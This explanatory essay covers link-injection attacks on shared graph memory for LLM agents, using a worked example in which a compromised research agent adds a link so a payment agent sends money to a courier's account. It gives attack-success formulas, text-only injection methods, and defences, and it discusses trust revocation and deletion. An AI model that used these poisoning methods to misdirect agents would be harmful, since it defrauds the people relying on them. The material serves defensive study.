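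The walk can find a passage about something the question doesn't mention. For example, if someone asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in, the triple leads to Montebello even though the question doesn't include that name. On 2Wiki, a benchmark of questions that need several passages, HippoRAG 2 had 90.4% of the necessary passages in its top five, compared with 76.5% for the best search by similarity alone.

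The original *HippoRAG* (2024) also used a random walk. According to *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026), the standard design keeps the same link probabilities for every question. A new link can therefore affect any later question whose walk passes near it.

### One added link

Suppose Ana's payment agent shares a graph memory with the agent that researches suppliers. The graph has four nodes: the supplier's name, the supplier's entry in the register, the topic "deliveries", and Ana's record of the courier's account. The supplier's name links to the register entry and to "deliveries", and "deliveries" links to the courier's record.

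The payment agent asks for the supplier's account number, so the walk starts at the supplier's name. Each step has a 50% chance of returning there and otherwise follows a random link, in either direction. (This leaves out the small starting weights for passages.) A dishonest courier has taken control of the research agent and uses it to add one link from the supplier's name to the courier's record.

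| Node | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | 0.622 | 0.621 |
| Register entry | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| "Deliveries" | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Courier's record | 0.044 | 0.138 |

Before the attack, the supplier's name splits its weight between two links, so the register entry gets 0.5 × 0.622 / 2 = 0.156. The attack adds a third link, which reduces the register entry's share to 0.5 × 0.621 / 3 = 0.103. The courier's record gets the same amount from the supplier's name, plus 0.5 × 0.138 / 2 = 0.034 from "deliveries", which makes it the top passage. Both passages are exactly as Ana stored them, and the agent never reads the added link.

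### Why checks on retrieved items miss the link

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, argue that no check limited to the retrieved items can catch this. The reasoning is short:

1. The check examines the retrieved items and where they came from.
2. Every retrieved item is genuine and trusted, both before and after the attacker adds the link.
3. The check therefore allows the action in both cases, just as having no check would.

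This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, because the link isn't copied but affects which number the agent copies. Labels could in principle track it, but in a shared memory every writer's links may influence every ranking. Fei and colleagues point out that each selected record would then need the labels of all the writers. Under the minimum rule, one untrusted writer would make every selected record untrusted.

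They instead propose giving each link its own trust level, based on who wrote the link or the text it came from, not on the items it joins. The courier's link, for example, is untrustworthy even though it joins two trustworthy items.

### Predicting which results an attacker can change

An attacker's link can divert only a limited amount of weight. Let α be the chance of jumping back to the start, π(s) the weight of starting point s before the attack, and d(s) the total weight of the links s already has. If the attacker adds a link of weight W from each starting point to a target passage, the target gains about

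(1 − α) Σₛ π(s) × W / (W + d(s))

The passage enters the results if this gain exceeds the gap between its old weight and that of the weakest selected passage. In the four-node example, the gain is 0.5 × 0.622 × 1/3 = 0.104 and the gap is 0.111, a ratio of 0.93, so the formula predicts that the attack will narrowly fail. The attack in fact succeeds. The prediction is wrong because the formula leaves out the weight that the register entry loses and the weight that leaves the courier's record and later returns to it.

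The formula is usually more accurate than that. Fei and colleagues tested it on four HippoRAG 2 graphs. The target entered the results in 2% of cases where the ratio was below 0.25 and in practically all cases where the ratio was at least 1. On a fifth graph, they recorded their predictions before attacking. For links of weight 1, they predicted that 34.2% of results would change, and 35.5% did. Most of the changes they failed to predict had ratios between 0.75 and 1, as in the example.

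Making a link heavier soon stops helping the attacker, because the fraction W / (W + d(s)) can never exceed 1. But six links with weights of at most 1 were enough to change between 32% and 50% of the results on the four graphs. The formula uses only the graph as it was before the attack, so a firm can also calculate in advance which questions are vulnerable.

### Why Graphiti's distance ranking is immune

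Graphiti, a graph memory from the company Zep, offers a ranking method that also depends on links. Zep's *Searching the Graph* explains that the system first finds relevant facts by meaning and keywords, then ranks those closest to a chosen node, such as the user, higher.

In the tests by Fei and colleagues, ten added links did not change the top ten results for any of 430 questions. Yet they say this method relies on links more heavily than HippoRAG 2's random walk does. What matters is how much an attacker's links can change. Two questions decide whether a ranking method is exposed:

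- Can a new link, or a limit on how much the system reads, bring a new item into the set of candidates?
- Can an item's score keep rising as an attacker adds links?

The method is exposed if the answer to either question is yes. Graphiti's distance ranking selects candidates by their content, and no fact can be closer to the chosen node than one link away. For 392 of the 430 questions, all the candidates were already one link away, so extra links could not bring any of them closer.

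This immunity has conditions. If a method adds a capped link bonus to a content score, links can still reorder two items whose content scores differ by less than the cap. The tests also measured distance from the user, who had links to almost everything. They did not cover a firm measuring distance from a rarely mentioned supplier, where one new link might bring a fact much closer.

Five of the ten ranking methods the team examined were exposed. Graphiti itself has an exposed option, which ranks facts by how often conversations mention them. The other speaker in a conversation could resubmit the victim's own genuine facts to push the fact needed to answer a question out of the top ten. On questions where ten resubmissions were enough to do this, 70% of the agent's previously correct answers became wrong, although it read no new facts.

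### From a wrong passage to a wrong payment

Fei and colleagues also gave an agent a tool for recording transfers in a test ledger. The agent had to answer a question to find out whom to pay. The attacker's links misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that the agent otherwise got right, and a check on the retrieved items allowed all 22. (The paper's abstract gives 28, which predates a revision of the study.) In another test, a compromised agent added links to a memory it shared with others and misdirected 14 of 132 actions.

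These rates are far below those at which the attacks changed the retrieved passages. HippoRAG 2 gives the model five passages, and the correct one often remains among them. In tests on long conversations, no answers became harmful when the ratio was below 1, and 8.1% did when it was above 1. Similarly, the payment agent might notice that the top record names the courier and use the register entry in second place. But the ledger results show that a model doesn't always choose correctly.

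Comparing memories with one another did not help either. The team ran the original code of A-MemGuard, the consensus defence, on 42 cases where an attack had made an answer wrong, and it prevented none of the errors. Without an attack, the agent gave 42 correct answers, and A-MemGuard spoiled 9 of them by discarding the necessary fact as an outlier.

### Whose links should count

The direct remedy is to repeat the selection without links from untrusted writers. In the four-node example, this removes the courier's link and puts the register entry back on top. But it can also remove another writer's honest links, which may be the only route to useful records. The team measured this on 694 questions about long conversations between two people. Each person took a turn as the attacker, and more than half of the questions needed something the other person had said.

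| Defence | Needed passages found, with no attack | Questions with a needed passage in the top five, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse everything the other person writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Ignore all of the other person's links | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Drop retrieved items near a suspect link | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

The two columns use different measures, and the figure in the second would be about 59% without an attack. Dropping items near a suspect link did more damage than the attack, because the attacker chooses what the link connects. If the link starts at the supplier's name, the defence drops the records about the supplier. The 0.1% comes from a harsh test that treats every link the other person made as suspect, but the defence also did badly when it flagged only the attack links.

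The own-records rule, which the team recommends, keeps everything in the store but limits which links count. When the payment agent searches, another writer's link counts only if that writer created the record at one end of it. For example, a research agent's link from its own note to the supplier's name would count, but its link from the supplier's name to Ana's record of the courier would not.

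The rule restores a limit that exists on the web. A spammer can normally add links only on pages the spammer controls, so a ring of spam pages can pass on only the weight those pages receive. In a shared graph memory, any writer can attach a link to someone else's starting point. Starting only from trusted nodes, as TrustRank does, did not solve this. A version that started only from the victim's own nodes left the attacker's links in place, and the share of needed passages it retrieved fell by 18 percentage points even without an attack.

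Fei and colleagues define selection integrity as a limit on influence. One writer may change the weights of other people's records only in proportion to the weight of the writer's own records. They prove that, for a random walk, the own-records rule meets this standard against changes to links. If ω is the weight on the attacker's records with added or changed links before the change and ω′ is the weight afterwards, the total change on everyone else's records is at most

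(2 / α) × (ω + ω′)

With α at 0.5, this is four times the combined weight. An attacker with no records therefore has no influence. The rule prevented every misdirected action in the ledger and shared-memory tests. It added 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per question, or 2 to 3% of the total time.

### Attackers who can write only text

Most of these attacks require permission to write links directly, but the memory system may create the links itself from a stranger's web page. The team added short passages connecting names from a question to names in other records, and HippoRAG 2 extracted links from them. On 200 questions, 36.5% of the results changed without containing any of the added passages. Similar passages about unrelated names changed nothing. The answering model then got 8 of the 140 questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and in 6 of those cases it had not read any of the attacker's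 text.

Filtering links alone made this attack worse when the attacker added many passages. Those passages spread their own starting weight to their neighbours and reduced the weight of the victim's passages. The full rule therefore also limits what another writer's text can add to the starting weights. With 20 added passages for each starting point, the results changed, without showing the attacker's text, for 26.5% of questions with no defence, 62% with only the link filter, and 8% with the full rule. None of the changes under the full rule removed a necessary passage.

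An attacker can still attach thousands of permitted records to the supplier's name to absorb weight that would otherwise reach the register entry. In the conversation tests, this could push a necessary passage out of the results for at most 9.7% of questions, and the results then usually included some of the attacker's text. Preventing this would mean limiting the weight of a writer's links or cutting off some of that writer's useful records too. The guarantee also applies to each writer separately, so an attacker with many fake identities can gain more influence.

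No independent team has replicated the results, and the same team designed the attacks and the defence. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) does not test the own-records rule, but it provides related evidence from a different attack, which altered HippoRAG 2's results by changing less than 0.1% of the graph's structure.

For Ana's firm, the rule works only if the memory records a web page as the writer of any link extracted from it. If the memory instead lists the payment agent as the writer of every link, the rule will treat them all as the agent's own and filter nothing. For payments, the firm could avoid the ranking by having the software look up the exact supplier in the register.

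## What happens to derived items when a source is later discredited?

Ana's agent wrote M1 and M2 from a web page with a score of 0.3. Suppose the supplier tells her the page is a fake, made by someone who copied the supplier's site. The firm lowers the page's score to 0. Whether M1 and M2 change too depends on how the system stores trust.

If the system copied a score into each memory when the agent wrote it, both memories still have 0.3, which is enough for an answer under MAP-Graph's thresholds. If the system instead calculates M2's score from the derivation graph at each read, it traces M2 back to the page and takes the minimum of 0 and 1.0, which is 0. An outdated score does more harm when the firm used to trust the source. If the number had come from the supplier's real portal, with a score of 0.9, and the firm then learned of a break-in there, a copied 0.9 would still be high enough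 to allow a high-risk payment.

### Storing trust or recalculating it

A trust score copied to a derived item is quick to read and survives the deletion of the item's parents, but when a source is discredited, the system has to find and correct every descendant. If the system instead recalculates the score at each reading, it only has to correct the source. However, it must keep all the links and intermediate items, and follow the links every time it reads a score. MAP-Graph does this, so its readings take longer as the number of ancestors grows.

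*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports how many derived memories can depend on one message. The researchers recorded everything in the model's context as a parent of whatever the model wrote. In one run, 967 derived memories had an average of 24.8 parents each, or about 24,000 links, and each message had an average of 58 derived descendants. In an artificial store of 100,000 items, where new memories drew on old ones, a typical message had about 13,000 descendants. Erasing them all took about 60 milliseconds, so correcting descendants is practical if the system has recorded the links.

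A system can also combine the two methods by keeping the copied scores, marking them as out of date when an ancestor changes, and recalculating only the marked ones. The old score is worth keeping with its date, because it explains why the agent made a payment in February that it would refuse in March.

The software should do the recalculation itself rather than leave it to the model. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested agents that could follow a link from each memory to its source but could do only limited checking. The agents often relied on outdated memories without looking at the record that had replaced the source.

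### Truth maintenance

Programs that reason from assumptions face the same problem when an assumption turns out to be wrong. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications. A justification is a set of other beliefs that together are enough to support the belief. It can also depend on the absence of a belief, as when a program assumes that a shop is open because it has no information that the shop is closed. The program holds a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is valid.

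When a source loses its trust, the program does the following:

1. It withdraws the source.
2. It finds the beliefs whose current support depends on that source.
3. For each one, it looks for another valid justification that does not lead back to the belief itself.
4. If there is none, it withdraws the belief and repeats the search for whatever depended on it.

Without the condition in step 3, two notes that cite each other could keep each other in use after their only real source was discredited. The store keeps withdrawn beliefs and their justifications, so it can restore them if the source turns out to be sound.

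The table shows how this applies to the supplier case. In the last column, the agent has looked up the supplier in the register and found the same account number.

| Belief | What would justify it | Page withdrawn, no other support | Page withdrawn, register agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier is due a monthly payment | Ana's instruction | held | held |
| This is the supplier's account number | the page, or the register | withdrawn | held |
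| Pay the supplier monthly to this account | both beliefs above | withdrawn | held |

If nothing else supports the account, the agent still knows that a payment is due but not where to send it, so it should ask Ana. If the register confirms the account, the payment instruction has the register's trust of 0.9.

A derivation graph alone would not give the second result, because the register is not one of M2's parents. The system has to record separately that the register supports the account number. Even then, replacing M2 with M3 is safer, because the fake page may have affected the rest of M2.

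The example also assumes that the supplier rejected the page and not the number. If the supplier says the number is wrong too, the agent should not keep it just because the register agrees. The supplier's statement is evidence against the claim itself, and it casts doubt on the register and on anything else the agent took from it.

De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) proposed working out the alternatives in advance. The program labels each belief with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. The payment's label would contain two sets, each pairing Ana's instruction with either the page or the register. When the page is discredited, the program ignores every set that includes it instead of revising beliefs one by one. It also records which assumptions contradict one another. These labels resemble the expressions for alternative sources in the discussion of the minimum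 rule, and they can grow quickly. A plan that rests on ten facts, each with two possible sources, could need 1,024 sets.

### What memory systems do now

Graphiti uses a rule close to Doyle's. According to Zep (2026), it links each fact to every raw source that produced or repeated it, and when two entries merge, the merged entry keeps both sets of links. If someone deletes a source, the system removes a fact only when no other source supports it. In Zep's example, deleting an intake chat removes a patient's preferred contact method, which appears only there, but not the patient's penicillin allergy, which also appears in a health record and a laboratory report.

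The rule works well only if the remaining sources are independent. If two other sites had copied the account number from the fake page, deleting the page would not remove the number, because two sources would still appear to support it.

Graphiti also doesn't rewrite the summaries of entries that other sources still support, so a summary can keep information from a deleted source. Nor does deleting a source restore facts that it had caused the system to mark as no longer valid, according to a written account of a talk by Zep's founder, Chalef (2026), in *Citation Needed*. Suppose the agent already had the supplier's correct number and the fake page replaced it. Deleting the page would remove the false number but leave the correct one marked as out of date, whereas Doyle's program would restore the correct number.

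Other systems withdraw items without erasing them. In *Verifiable Memory* (2026), a deleted memory no longer appears in ordinary searches, but its content and the reason for deleting it stay available for inspection. MAP-Graph similarly marks the descendants of a withdrawn source and keeps them for audit. Keeping these records is useful when a source is discredited, because the firm will want to know what the agent did with the false number, but it is unsuitable when a person wants private information erased.

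A third approach is to let memories fade or expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that systems more often lower the rank of old memories than delete them, and the right query can still retrieve a low-ranked memory. Expiry dates set a firmer limit, but a derived memory can outlast its source's expiry date. If M1 expires after 28 days and the agent writes M2 from it on day 27, M2 may get a fresh 28 days. A derived item should instead take the earliest expiry date among its parents, which is the minimum rule applied to time.

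### Tests of deletion and correction

Several studies from 2026 tested whether deleting a stored item also removes what the agent wrote from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deleted or corrected stored items, or changed the tools they depended on, in six memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available afterwards, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions used outdated information. The first range may overstate the problem because it appears to count derived items that another source still supports, which Graphiti keeps on purpose.

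Zhao and colleagues' method takes every affected item out of use before trying to repair it. The order matters for Ana, because a monthly payment could fall due while the agent is still rewriting its notes. The method left no affected item in use, but this follows from its design, given that the test supplied complete records of which items came from which. The repair results are more informative. On one benchmark, the method restored 45.1% of the repairable items after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. On the other, it restored 33.1% and 5.1%. A correction gives the agent new information to use in the rewrite, so the firm should ask the supplier for the right number as well as deleting the wrong one.

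Summaries can retain information from a source after it is deleted. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues gave an agent a private code, let the system summarise the conversation, and then deleted the original message. One direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with less familiar wording. Agents that had never received the code never produced it. The summaries were made by joining the stored messages together, so they preserved codes better than most real summaries would.

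Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, recovered about 20% of such codes from summaries that a language model had condensed. Deleting the original message did not change that figure. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries as well reduced it to zero, although this part of the study used only 50 conversations.

Ameur and colleagues also ran Mem0 on 60 messages and asked it to forget some of them. It deleted 20 memories, but six secrets remained in its history file, where it saves the text of each memory it deletes.

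### How much has to go

Ameur and colleagues' system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on its parents' keys. Destroying a discredited source's key therefore makes everything derived from that source unreadable, including copies in backups, without a search for the derived items. Attackers who held every file and the current keys recovered none of 71 planted secrets with this system, compared with 70 with ordinary deletion.

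The drawback is that the system also loses memories that the deleted source hardly affected, just as label creep makes it distrust memories that an untrusted source hardly affected. If a memory draws on f messages and someone removes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability of about (1 − p)^f. Removing 1% of messages leaves 96% of memories that draw on four messages, but only 37% of those that draw on 100.

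The researchers compared an agent that summarised whole sessions, using older summaries too, with one that took notes on four messages at a time. The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely each agent's answers matched the correct wording.

| | Whole sessions | Four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages behind each memory, on average | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after removing 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
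| Answer score before removal | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after removing 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Short notes were better on every measure, and rewriting from the remaining messages repaired the damage in both cases. The experiments used fairly small models, and the questions covered only facts that should have survived the deletion. But the results suggest that a firm can reasonably withdraw everything that drew on a bad source, provided it keeps the good sources to rewrite from.

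### Retracted papers

When a scientific journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper online with a notice, much as a memory system marks a discredited item and keeps it for audit. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction.

Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, studied citations of a paper retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose wording they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Of 152 papers that cited some of those citing papers, 23 might have passed on the false results second-hand.

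A citation doesn't prove that an author relied on the retracted result. Still, the record shows the weakness of marking only the source, because many readers meet the claim in a later paper that carries no retraction notice. An agent that reads M2 without following its arrows would likewise miss a mark on the source.

### What a system cannot take back

Withdrawing M2 prevents further payments based on it but does not reverse those already made. If the graph links M2 to each payment the agent made from it, the firm can identify which transfers to report to the bank. Erasing M2 and its links would destroy that record.

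After the first payment, the bank's records show a transfer to the supplier at the false account number. The agent may later read those records through a trusted tool and treat them as confirmation that the number is correct. The records show only where the agent sent the money, so the system has to trace the number through the payment back to the fake page.

Even without a copy, an agent may be able to infer a deleted claim from other material. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets that a reader could infer by combining several ordinary messages. After each message that stated a secret was deleted, along with everything derived from it, a language model could still infer the secret in 85 to 99% of cases. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, the figure was still 39 to 76%. The test deliberately included several ways to infer each secret,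 so a typical false claim would probably be harder to infer. Even so, the firm should search for the number itself as well as for items derived from M2.

The system can't control copies outside the store. The agent may have emailed the account number to the bookkeeper or passed it to another firm's agent, and Ana may have typed it into her accounting software. The firm can record where its agent sent each item and send corrections there, but it can't make the recipients apply them.
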